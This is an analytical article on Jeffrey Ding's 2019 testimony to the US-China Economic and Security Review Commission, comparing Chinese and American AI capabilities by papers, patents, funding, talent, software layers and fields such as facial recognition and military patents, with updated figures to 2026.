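# Jeffrey Ding's 2019 testimony on China's AI capabilities

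## The hearing, the claim Ding disputed, and his account of China's AI plan

On 7 June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in Washington that China was not poised to overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Many American officials and writers thought at the time that it was. Ding compared the two countries one measure at a time, described China's AI policies and leading companies, and closed with advice to Congress. He took almost all of his figures from surveys and databases that other people had published, and his own contribution was a way of sorting them.

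### The Commission and the hearing

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor the economic relationship between the United States and China and to report every year on what it means for national security. Its twelve members serve two-year terms. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Fact Sheet*, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader choose three each. In 2019 the members included two former senators, James Talent and Carte Goodwin, but no sitting members of Congress.

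The usual description of Ding's appearance as "congressional testimony" is therefore loose. He spoke in a Senate office building, in a room that the Senate Finance Committee had helped to secure, and the Commission notified the leaders of both chambers afterwards. But the people questioning him could only make recommendations, not introduce bills or vote on them. The list of appearances on Ding's website has separate entries for the Commission's hearings and the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing of September 2023.

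The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) records that the hearing had one panel each on AI, new materials and new energy. "Military-civil fusion" is the Chinese government's programme for linking commercial production and research institutes with the armed forces. Ding opened the first panel. He was followed by Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, whose topics included military AI. According to CSET's summary, Toner emphasized people and data as the sources of progress in AI, and asked for immigration reform and work on technical standards.

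Ding was then finishing a doctorate in international relations as a Rhodes Scholar and led research on China at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A year earlier he had published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on Chinese AI strategy that drew on his own translations of Chinese policy documents. He also wrote ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, with just over 4,000 subscribers.

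### The claim that China was about to lead

Ding cited *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, for the view he opposed. Lee granted that China still lagged. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, he argued that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery", in which brilliant researchers decide who wins, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with plenty of data do. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that what now mattered was speed, execution, capital and data, and that China had the edge in all four.

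Lee argued that China's advantage in data depended on more than the amount. He conceded that Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent, but said Tencent's data was easier to learn from because its users shared a language and a set of habits. Tencent also knew far more about each user, because its WeChat app combines the functions of a dozen American apps, from messaging to payments to hailing a taxi. At New York University he predicted that China could pull ahead in business AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. His main worry was that automation would wipe out jobs in both countries, and he thought this mattered more than which country led.

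The commissioners who chaired the hearing were worried about competition with China in AI. Thea Lee said in her opening statement that continued American leadership was "not guaranteed", and called China's state-directed push for a decisive advantage a significant threat. She noted that Beijing planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Her co-chair, Robin Cleveland, warned that American universities and companies might unwittingly help the Chinese military, since research done with a civilian laboratory can pass freely to the armed forces. Neither said that China was already ahead, but both implied that it was gaining fast and that its government's planning was the reason. Ding went on to question both points.

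### The AI abstraction problem

Ding first objected to how loosely people use the term "AI." It can mean anything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so a claim that one country leads in all of it is too vague to test. He called this the AI abstraction problem. One of his examples was a 2018 white paper in which a House subcommittee on information technology warned that China's fast-growing investment in AI put American leadership at risk. As evidence, the subcommittee cited only China's total spending on research and development, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

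His remedy was to cut "national AI capabilities" into pieces small enough to measure, and he did so in three ways:

- **Inputs and outputs.** Inputs are what a country puts into research, chiefly money and trained people. Outputs are what comes out, such as papers and patents. Ding wanted both, because some inputs never turn into anything useful, while a count of outputs misses what a country's money and people may yet produce.
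- **Layers of the AI value chain.** At the bottom is the foundation layer, the shared software and platforms on which developers build. Above it sits the technology layer, with such things as speech recognition, and at the top the application layer, the finished products.
- **Subdomains.** Teaching a machine to recognise faces is a different job from teaching it to read Chinese, and a country may be good at one and poor at the other.

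These three ways of dividing AI capabilities overlap. For example, a Chinese patent on facial recognition counts as an output and also belongs to the subdomain of computer vision. Ding found that the United States led in the quality of inputs and outputs, at the foundation layer, and in several of the most important subdomains, while China had strengths elsewhere, including in facial recognition.

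The method makes claims testable, but it does not settle how much weight each measure should get. Ding's 2018 report had combined its measures into one index, which put China at about half the American level. Kai-Fu Lee and Ding disagree about the weighting. Someone who believes that the age of discovery is over can accept all of Ding's figures on elite researchers and shared software and reply that those advantages are out of date. Ding did look at applications, where Lee's argument is strongest, but he judged that research quality and the foundation layer would continue to matter, and his overall verdict depends on that judgement as well as on the numbers.

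### The plan of 2017

Thea Lee's remark about 2030 was based on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Ding treated it as the main guide to Chinese AI policy, though not the start of it. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) showed that AI had already appeared in a 2016 national plan for emerging industries, and that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the AIDP came out. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which two professors who advised on the plan called a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

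The State Council set goals in three stages, each with a target for the yearly output of the "core" AI industry and another for "related" industries:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some fields of AI | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion |

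The 2030 targets came to about $150 billion and $1.5 trillion at the exchange rate of the time. Ding calculated in his 2018 report that even the 2020 target required a tenfold rise in three years, though he had to take the starting point from a market-research firm and assume that the government had a similar number in mind. He also noticed that the line between core and related industry was unclear. In some Chinese plans, "core" meant technology that any industry could use, and "related" meant products such as smart vehicles and robots.

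Local governments carried out much of the AIDP. Within a year of its release, 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had issued their own AI plans, and the output targets in those plans added up to nearly three times the national goal for 2020. These targets look more like bids for attention and money than forecasts, and a later history, Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), supports that reading. It describes how provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs with research parks and subsidies, and how officials steered existing state venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions where private investors rarely went.

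Ding's account of policy also covered talent and technical standards. In 2018 he had described two efforts to build talent, which the planners called "gathering" and "training". Gathering meant recruiting researchers from abroad through national and local programmes, while Chinese technology companies opened institutes overseas to hire people who would not move. Training, which was slower, meant making AI an academic discipline in its own right and founding pilot institutes to teach it. China also wanted a larger say in writing international technical standards, which matter because a company whose methods become the norm has a head start over those that must adapt.

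### The national team

The central government also picked five companies, which Ding called the "national team". The Ministry of Science and Technology assigned each one a field in which to build a shared national platform: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent, speech for iFlytek and computer vision for SenseTime.

Such a team differs from China's "national champions", the firms, often state-owned, that the government builds up with money and protection, as it had tried to do in computer chips. The team's members were commercial companies that had made their names before the ministry gave them their assignments, and Baidu and Alibaba had shares listed in New York. They had still benefited from state policy, since, as Singer and Sheehan point out, regulation and censorship had shielded Chinese internet companies from their main Western rivals.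 But a commercial firm follows a government's plan where the plan suits its business, which was one of Ding's reasons for doubting that Beijing ran China's AI development as a single, centrally controlled effort.

These firms also relied on American technology, a weakness that senior people in China discussed openly. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, reminded the legislators of the American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had depended on American parts and nearly collapsed without them. He called it a disaster that China must not repeat, and urged the country to develop its own core technologies, including chips and basic software.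 He said that no Chinese company was in the top ten of one 2018 ranking of AI chip makers.

Tan also told the legislators that a University of Oxford report, evidently Ding's, had put China's AI capabilities at roughly half those of the United States. Ding used the estimate to calm Americans, while Tan used it to urge his own government to move faster. ChinAI ran the first partial English translation of the lecture.

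### Promises and results

Ding told the Commission not to assume that China would carry out the plan, citing problems with earlier programmes. The state had put large sums into a national semiconductor fund, but the country still relied on foreign chips. Local governments that rushed into robotics had paid for the same projects several times over. The "megaprojects", the largest state research programmes, had tended to favour laboratories with good connections over those with the best ideas. This last criticism applied directly to AI, which had become a megaproject in February 2017. Tan saw a similar problem from inside the system and told the legislators that some local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI with no realistic plan.

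By official figures, the industry has nonetheless met its main targets. The ministry of industry valued the core AI industry at RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), and at RMB 77 billion for the first half of 2020, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020). At that rate, the full-year total would have been just above the 2020 target of RMB 150 billion. By June 2022 the ministry's figure had passed RMB 400 billion, the target for 2025, as China Banking News reported. The minister put the 2025 figure at more than RMB 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for that year and more than the target for 2030.

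It is unclear how much of this rise is growth and how much is a change in what is counted. The official total rose about eightfold from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2022. Yet a research institute under the same ministry found that China's AI industry as a whole grew by only 15 per cent in 2020, to about $43.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021). That sum, roughly RMB 300 billion, is double the 2020 target for core industry but less than a third of the target for related industries, so whether China met its target depends on which category the sum belongs in. The gap between estimates has since widened. CCID, another institute under the ministry, puts the core industry at RMB 4.77 trillion, about four times the minister's figure, in Invest in China's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. The abstraction problem Ding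 saw in American claims is just as serious in the Chinese government's targets.

The boom in output also does not show that Ding was wrong about waste, because an industry can grow quickly while much of the public money spent on it goes to duplicate projects. According to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026), the head of the state planning agency said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would pass RMB 10 trillion by 2030. The State Council chose the same figure in 2017.

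## Papers, patents, money and people: the input and output indicators

Ding compared research strength on four indicators: papers, patents, money and people. Each had a simple figure that could alarm Americans, and he usually replied that the figure measured quantity and that the United States led in quality. His spoken summary at the hearing is less precise than his written statement in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing record, and it misleads on one point about patents and one about money.

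### Papers

China passed the United States in the yearly number of AI papers in 2006. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), a statistical survey based at Stanford University, put China's share of the AI papers published in 2017 at 25 per cent and the United States' share at 17 per cent. Ding took his figures on papers from this survey, including the citation figures he used to correct for quality. He wrote that in 2016 Chinese AI papers drew 15 per cent fewer citations than the world average, while American papers drew 83 per cent more.

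These percentages are based on field-weighted citation impact, which is the average number of citations to a country's papers divided by the world average for papers of the same year, subject and type. A score of 1 is average, so Ding's figures amount to 0.85 for China and 1.83 for the United States. Multiplying the score by the number of papers gives a rough total of citations. To match the American total, China would need about 2.15 times as many papers as the United States (1.83 ÷ 0.85). Based on the 2017 shares, it published 1.47 times as many, which would put its total at about two-thirds of the American one.

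It is unclear where Ding got China's score of 0.85. Shoham and colleagues used that number in their text only as an example of how to read the scale, as did the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). China's actual score appeared only as a line on a chart. Ding may have read 0.85 off the chart, or he may have mistaken the example for a result. Either way, his figure was probably close, since Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019) gave China 0.72 for 2013 and 0.96 for 2017.

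A bigger problem is that the gap was closing quickly. Caixin Global's January 2019 article, published five months before the hearing, put the American score at 1.49 for 2017, down from a peak of 1.96 in 2014. On those scores, China needed about 1.55 times the American volume to match the American total, and it already had 1.47 times. With one more year of data, China rises from two-thirds of the American total to about 95 per cent. Six months after the hearing, the AI Index put the citation impact of American papers about 50 per cent above that of Chinese papers, whereas Ding's figures had implied 115 per cent.

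Ding's own source also contained evidence that pointed the other way. Shoham and colleagues reported that the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which rejects most submissions, accepted almost as many papers from China (265) as from the United States (268). China's acceptance rate was lower, at 21 per cent against 29, because it had submitted more papers.

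An average is an odd measure of a country's strength. If a country publishes a thousand papers that score 1.8 and then adds a thousand that score 0.4, its average drops to 1.1, though it has lost none of its good research. Citations also depend on how well connected an author is. Shoham and colleagues found that 76 per cent of Chinese AI authors had never published from outside their home region, against 38 per cent of American ones, and that authors who moved gathered more citations. Isolation may therefore explain some of the gap that Ding attributed to quality.

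China has since overtaken the United States in total citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the same survey, gives China 17.8 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3 per cent. Chinese papers received 20.6 per cent of citations and American papers 12.6 per cent. These figures imply that an American paper still receives, on average, about one and a half times as many citations as a Chinese one, much the same ratio as in the 2019 edition. But China now publishes 2.4 times as many papers, more than enough to make up the difference. The calculation is rough because the survey has changed databases and could not assign a country to 39 per cent of the 2024 publications.

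The United States contributed to 46 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024 and China to 41, a narrower US lead than in 2021, when the counts were 64 and 33. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni extrapolated from papers published through 2018 and expected China to lead in the most-cited 1 per cent by 2025. The top hundred is a far smaller group, about one paper in 2,600, so this comparison does not settle whether they were right, but the trend is the one they described.

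### Patents

China's patent office has received more first filings of AI inventions than any other since 2014, according to a 2019 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. Ding used two other findings from the report to qualify this lead. Applicants who filed first in China also filed abroad for only 4 per cent of their applications, compared with 32 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for Japan. China also ranked fifth, far behind the United States, in highly cited patent families (a family is all the filings that cover one invention). At the hearing, Ding conflated the 4 per cent figure with a different measure, the share of patents recognised by all three of the American, Japanese and European offices.

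Foreign filing is a reasonable test of a patent's value, because applicants will usually pay for it only if they hope to sell or defend the invention abroad. The test can undervalue inventions from companies whose main market is China, since they may have no reason to seek protection elsewhere. WIPO's figures also group patents by the office where they were first filed, so a Chinese company that files first in the United States adds to the American total.

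Ding's third correction was about incentives. Chinese governments subsidise patents, and he cited an econometric study by Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi, who concluded that the subsidies inflated China's patent counts by more than 20 per cent. Even that much inflation is too small to explain the present gap. In 2024, according to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide (roughly 98,000) and the United States for 12.1 per cent (roughly 16,000). Correcting for 20 per cent inflation would cut China's lead from about six to one to about five to one. The Stanford figures also count grants, which an examiner has approved, whereas Ding was discussing applications.

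The United States has kept more of its quality lead in patents than in papers. According to Stanford HAI, American patents received 51.9 per cent of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 per cent. It estimates that 44 per cent of Chinese AI patents remain uncited after ten years, against 19 per cent of American ones. However, applicants everywhere prefer to cite patents from their own country, and counting from 2010 favours the United States, which was ahead early and still had 42.8 per cent of new grants in 2015.

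Chinese applicants still rarely file abroad. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the share of Chinese applications filed internationally at under 10 per cent. Even so, volume may be making up for lower quality, as it did with papers. If American applicants still file 32 per cent of their inventions abroad and China has six times as many patents, China would match the American number by filing a little over 5 per cent of its own abroad. MUFG's figure is consistent with China reaching that share but does not establish it.

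### Money

Ding had already criticised a House subcommittee for citing China's total research spending as if it were spending on AI. In a footnote he called this "one of the clearest examples of the AI abstraction problem in practice". He offered two comparisons in its place, one of governments and one of companies.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology planned to spend $950 million a year on strategic AI projects in the public sector and state-owned enterprises. The United States government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. These figures measure different things, since the Chinese one is a single ministry's plan that leaves out other ministries and local funds such as Tianjin's, while the American one is past spending across the government. Ding called such figures "very murky" at the hearing and put more weight on companies, whose research budgets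 he thought were most likely much larger than both.

Of the 20 software and computer services companies that spent the most on research in 2018, twelve were American, three Chinese, three Japanese and two European. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent the most, at nearly $15 billion. Ding told the commissioners that the twelve-to-three comparison was evidence of an American lead in AI spending. He didn't mention a caveat from his own footnote, that these are the companies' total research budgets, which don't show how much went on AI. Using them to compare AI spending is a version of the mistake he had found in the House paper, though his proxy is better, since a software company's research is much closer to AI than a whole country's, which includes medicine and farming. But his comparison counts companies rather than adding up their spending, and it omits any company classed as a hardware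 maker, however much AI research it does.

A critic could call this special pleading, because Ding corrected the counts that favoured China but not one that favoured the United States. He also used uncorrected patent counts for facial recognition and military technology. The lead in corporate spending was probably real, but his evidence for it was the weakest of the four.

No current source gives AI research spending for both countries on the same basis. The nearest substitute is investment in AI companies, where the American lead has grown. *Production and Trade of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, puts the United States at 54 per cent of the world's AI venture capital over 2017 and 2018, and China at 28 per cent in 2018. For 2023, *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives about $55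 billion for the United States and just under $20 billion for China. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*.

Counting only private investment understates China's effort, because the state also invests through its own venture funds. ITIF cites research that traced $184 billion from government funds into 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This averages about $8 billion a year, far too little to close the gap. The research also uses a broad definition of AI that includes big data, robotics and automation. Using a commercial database, ITIF itself counted only 1,944 AI companies in mainland China.

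### People

Ding thought that talent might be the most valuable input of all, and he divided it in two. AI practitioners can take existing AI packages and apply them to a particular problem, often without an advanced degree. AI experts push the research forward, and usually have more patents and publications to their names. He argued that China was second only to the United States in practitioners but far behind in experts, and he cited three surveys:

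| Survey | What it found | Ding's category |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Research Institute, 2017 | China 39,200 people (13% of the world total), US 78,700 (26%) | Practitioners |
| Tsinghua University, 2018 | China second, with about 65% as many as the US | Practitioners |
| Element AI, 2018 | China 2% of the world's experts, US 41% | Experts |
| Tsinghua University, 2018 | China sixth in top talent | Experts |

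The United States has between one and a half and twenty times as much AI talent as China, depending on how talent is defined. Even the two broad counts differ, with China at half the American total in Tencent's figures and nearly two-thirds in Tsinghua's, probably because the two teams looked in different places. Tencent counted employees of AI companies, as Ding had noted in his 2018 report. The Tsinghua researchers found that 81.3 per cent of China's AI talent worked in universities, so a survey of companies would miss most of it and make China look weaker.

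Element AI's twenty-to-one ratio needs similar care. Ding's 2018 report linked that survey with methods that use LinkedIn profiles or conference author lists, and LinkedIn is likely to miss many people in China. Tsinghua's sixth place supports the direction of the gap, but a ranking cannot confirm its size. There was also some evidence that AI researchers in the United States were more experienced, with nearly half having worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter in China.

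The distinction between experts and practitioners was new in Ding's work. In 2018 he had labelled the same Tencent figures, 39,200 and 78,700, "AI experts". By 2019 he was counting them as practitioners, which fit better. The correction was useful, but it shows how easily the same headcount can be used to support a claim about either group.

More recent data suggest that China has gained most in top AI researchers, where Ding thought it weakest. MUFG, citing The Economist, reports that China and the United States now lead the world in this group. That ranking is based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and assigns each paper to the country where its first author works. The earlier ranking, which used a different method, placed China sixth.

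Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far". The full 2026 report counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors there, more than four times as many as in India, the next-highest country in the count. But the data supplier identifies talent only outside China, so the count can't be used to judge whether the United States or China leads. The data do show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, which is a weakness for the country.

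### The single index of 2018

The index in Ding's 2018 report, which he named the AI Potential Index, scored China at 17 and the United States at 33, on a scale where 100 would mean complete control of the technology. He chose four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector), estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver, and took the plain average:

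- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 17
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 33

China led only in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users. The index let him test the claim that data matters most. He reported that data would need over four times the weight of each of the other drivers for the countries to tie, but his figures require a little more than five times.

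Ding called the index a first cut, and it has clear weaknesses. The number of phone users is a crude measure of data. Half of the research score came from each country's share of presentations at the 2015 AAAI conference, which was 48.4 per cent for the United States and 20.5 per cent for China. In 2018, the two countries had almost equal numbers of accepted papers.

The 2019 indicators do not combine unlike things, and they account for quality, so a reader can see where China is gaining and where it is not. However, none of the four covers chips or data, which together made up half of the index. Chips were America's strongest driver in 2018 and data was the only driver in which China led, so the omission does not clearly favour either country.

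### How the four gaps have moved

China has overtaken the United States only in papers, and only by total citations. The United States still leads in average citations, the measure Ding used, but by a smaller margin. The gap in top researchers has narrowed, though nobody has measured by how much using Ding's criteria. American patents remain more influential, and the gap in funding has widened.

| Indicator | Ding's figures, China against US | Latest figures, China against US | Change |
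|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Citation impact 0.85 against 1.83 | 20.6% against 12.6% of citations | Reversed in total, narrowed on average |
| Patents | Fifth against first for highly cited families | 29.8% against 51.9% of patent citations | Still open |
| Money | 3 against 12 of the top 20 software companies by research budget | $12.4 billion against $285.9 billion of private investment | Widened, on a different measure |
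| People | 2% against 41% of experts | Both countries lead in top researchers | Narrowed |

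## Software foundations, applications and military patents: the comparison by layer and field

Ding also compared China and the United States layer by layer and field by field. His evidence for this comparison is thinner than his evidence on papers, patents, money and people, and it is also the comparison that has changed most since 2019.

### Startups and the software underneath them

China looked strongest in the upper two layers, where new companies turn techniques into products. In his written statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding acknowledged that Chinese startups had received 48 per cent of the world's funding for AI startups in 2017, compared with 38 per cent for American ones. The boom was very recent. Of all the AI companies ever founded in China, 55 per cent dated from 2014 to 2016, and more than 90 per cent of all investment in Chinese AI came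 in those three years.

The Chinese lead did not last, and the 2017 result may partly reflect the database it came from, which belonged to the research firm CB Insights. NCSES put the American share at 54 per cent for 2017 and 2018 together. The two figures are consistent only if the American share jumped in 2018, so the sources probably count different companies and deals.

Ding thought observers were looking at the wrong layer. A 2018 white paper from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology found that 66 per cent of the world's open-source AI software (code that anyone may use and alter) had its main developers in the United States, and only 13 per cent in China. As Ding reported it, the figure does not account for how many people use each piece of software, so it may understate the American lead. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were by far the most widely used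 platforms for building AI.

There is also reason to suspect the opposite bias. Baidu, Huawei and Peking University contributed to the white paper, which called open-source software "an area that must be fought for in seizing global dominance in AI". Organisations that hope for state support have a motive to stress how far behind the country is. Ding told the commissioners, in support of his case, that Chinese analysts tend to play down China's advantages. If so, their figures will tend to overstate the American lead.

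### Why free software is an advantage

At the hearing, Senator Talent asked whether China might let Americans develop the foundational technology and then steal it. Helen Toner answered that a researcher who learns the formula for a better rocket fuel can take it home and use it at once, whereas TensorFlow and PyTorch, which Google and Facebook give away, are valuable to those companies because researchers everywhere use them. Each new user makes the platform more attractive to others, and nobody can take that network of users back to China.

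Toner went too far in adding that researchers could not use the platforms for their own benefit. A Chinese company can download TensorFlow and build a surveillance system with it, but that does not give the company Google's influence over how other people work. Ding wrote in his statement that such influence helps companies recruit top talent, shape technical standards and attract more users to their products. Elsa Kania replied that the Chinese government was setting up its own open platforms, and she expected some of them to become more widely used in the long term.

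### Chinese models in American products

China gained ground in the foundation layer with large general-purpose models, which Ding's statement did not cover. Many companies now build on these models, much as they built on TensorFlow in 2019. The strongest are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months.

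American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, and lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses. These examples come from a November 2026 investigation by two Republican committee chairmen. In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' popularity to low cost, ease of customisation and "near-frontier performance", and finds that no American open-weight model can compete on both price and performance.

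The chairmen consider this a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They reason, much as Toner did with the countries reversed, that whoever supplies the tools everyone builds on gains influence. By the standard Ding applied in 2019, China has made a real gain in the layer where he thought the American lead was clearest.

How much influence the gain brings is less certain. The chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay billions to remove. But replacing a model does not require removing hardware, and a company that uses one for routine tasks can often switch quickly. Switching is harder for a company that has retrained the model on its own data or designed a product around its quirks. Once a company has downloaded the weights, the Chinese developer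 cannot withdraw them.

The House Homeland Security Committee also argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If the committee is right, a gap of a few months understates the American lead in original research, because the Chinese developers need an American model to learn from. This makes little difference to adoption, since a company that wants a cheap model has no commercial reason to care how the developer made it. Some legislators want to compete for those customers. A bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

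### Chips, the missing indicator

Ding's 2019 comparison oddly had no measure of computing power, even though chips had been America's strongest driver in his 2018 index. He discussed chips at the hearing only when Commissioner Roy Kamphausen invited him to argue against his own case. Ding said the leading designs had already shifted from Intel's to ARM's and then to Nvidia's, and that a further shift to chips customised for AI might give newcomers an opening. But he added that American designers had built up advantages through long investment and learning by doing.

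In October 2022, the American advantage in chips was still large enough for Washington to use it against China by restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips. The restrictions would have achieved little if Chinese manufacturers could have supplied equivalents, so an indicator for computing power would have strengthened Ding's argument. But it might also have led him to expect a wider gap in models than the present one, since Chinese developers have come within months of the American leaders despite their poorer access to chips.

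### Five fields

Ding's third division was by subdomain, and it mixed technical fields such as computer vision with areas of use such as driving or war. He gave figures for only two of the five subdomains he compared, and both were raw patent counts.

| Field | Who Ding thought was ahead | Evidence in his statement |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | China | 900 patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 |
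| Chinese-language processing and speech | China | Closeness to Chinese users |
| Business applications | United States | Corporate culture and more standardised data |
| Autonomous vehicles | United States | A "sizeable lead", without a figure |
| Military applications | United States | Over 700 patents from 2003 to 2015, against fewer than 100 |

Many of the facial recognition patents belonged to startups, including SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Ding attributed China's strength to the state's demand for surveillance and to data-sharing between the Ministry of Public Security and private companies. This is a plausible explanation for the lead, and a reason to think it would not carry over to fields where the police have no useful data to share.

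Chinese companies' advantage in language was narrow. They had better access to people who speak and write Chinese, which helps with Chinese text but is little evidence of better methods. Ding noted that Microsoft had made substantial inroads even there. In 2019 a company would normally build separate systems to read Chinese, read English and recognise images. One large model can now do all three, so a lead in a single language is less useful as a separate measure.

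Ding directly contradicted Kai-Fu Lee on business applications but gave no figures to support his view. He wrote that the United States had a "decisive advantage" in many of them, and repeated the point in his spoken testimony. CSET nevertheless wrote in its summary of the hearing that he described China's "comparative success in adopting business applications of AI", which is nearly the opposite of what he said.

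Ding suggested to Commissioner Thea Lee that the turning point for driving would come when cars reached "level four", at which they need no human driver within a defined area, because that might create an almost completely new industry. Companies in both countries have since reached that level. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Baidu began to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. The gap of about two years fits Ding's view that the Americans were ahead.

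### Whether China's data advantage would last

Ding also relied on the example of self-driving cars in his best answer to the claim that China would win because it had more data. Commissioner Michael Wessel, who was worried about theft, thought that data sets such as Waymo's were the core of the technology and that American companies left them exposed. He said he had heard that self-driving cars could not yet interpret a branch falling in front of them.

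Ding agreed that security mattered, but distinguished between collecting data and simulating it. Waymo's cars had gathered data on public roads, but the company had also logged millions of miles in simulation. If simulation became more important, a company could use computing power to generate much of the data it needed, and China's larger population would matter less. Ding's omission of chips from his indicators is even more awkward if computing power can partly replace data, the one resource in which his 2018 index had put China ahead.

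Wessel's example of a falling branch shows a limit of simulation. Engineers can simulate thousands of falling branches once they know branches are a problem, but they usually need experience on real roads to discover which problems to simulate. Kania made the more general point that the value of data depends on the application. She thought China's advantage could be exaggerated but was real in some areas, and named precision medicine as an area to watch.

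Ding also questioned whether a data set belongs to a country. He said American universities work with Chinese partners on medical data and publish papers based on Chinese patients. Wessel asked whether the Americans had access to the data but could not use it free of the Chinese government's control. "Exactly," Ding replied. This concession weakens his point considerably, because the Chinese government could end that access.

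### Military patents

Ding's boldest claim was that American innovation in military AI "laps the rest of the world". He based it on work by Jon Schmid, whose dissertation he described as unpublished and attributed to Georgia State instead of Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech's *Dissertation Defense Announcement*, Schmid studied why some states produce more military technology than others and how that technology spreads. Ding himself used the data to compare AI in the United States and China.

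The count covers military patents from 2003 to 2015 with the word "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract. The standard international patent codes class a Sega electronic dart game as a weapon and leave out military transport and command systems. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, therefore used a commercial classification in which specialists sort patents by hand. If he used the same method in the dissertation, the count's criterion for "military" is sound.

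The evidence that these patents involve AI is much weaker. A remotely piloted drone is unmanned even if it contains no AI, and one of the patents in Schmid's article is for refuelling one drone from another. A program that picks out targets in satellite images may use a great deal of AI without either search term appearing in the patent's abstract. At the hearing Ding nonetheless called the patents in his count "military patents related to AI", although he had criticised others for using the term this loosely.

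The total for 2003 to 2015 also favours the country that started earlier, and it stops before AlphaGo's victory and the AIDP. Konaev and Abdulla (2021), in *Trends in Robotics Patents*, counted military robotics patents by year and found that the United States led until 2015, when Russia passed it, and that China took first place after 2016. Over the whole period from 2005 to 2019, the United States had just over a quarter of the world total and China was a very close second. Ding could not have used this study, which appeared two years after the hearing, but by its annual count the United States had already lost its lead when he spoke.

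The totals in the two counts are not comparable. Konaev and Abdulla found only 446 military robotics patents worldwide, fewer than Schmid's total for the United States alone, because they counted only robotics inventions with at least one granted patent. But the gap between a seven-to-one lead and a near tie is too large to treat the seven-to-one lead as a settled fact about military AI.

### What Talent, Kania and Ding agreed on

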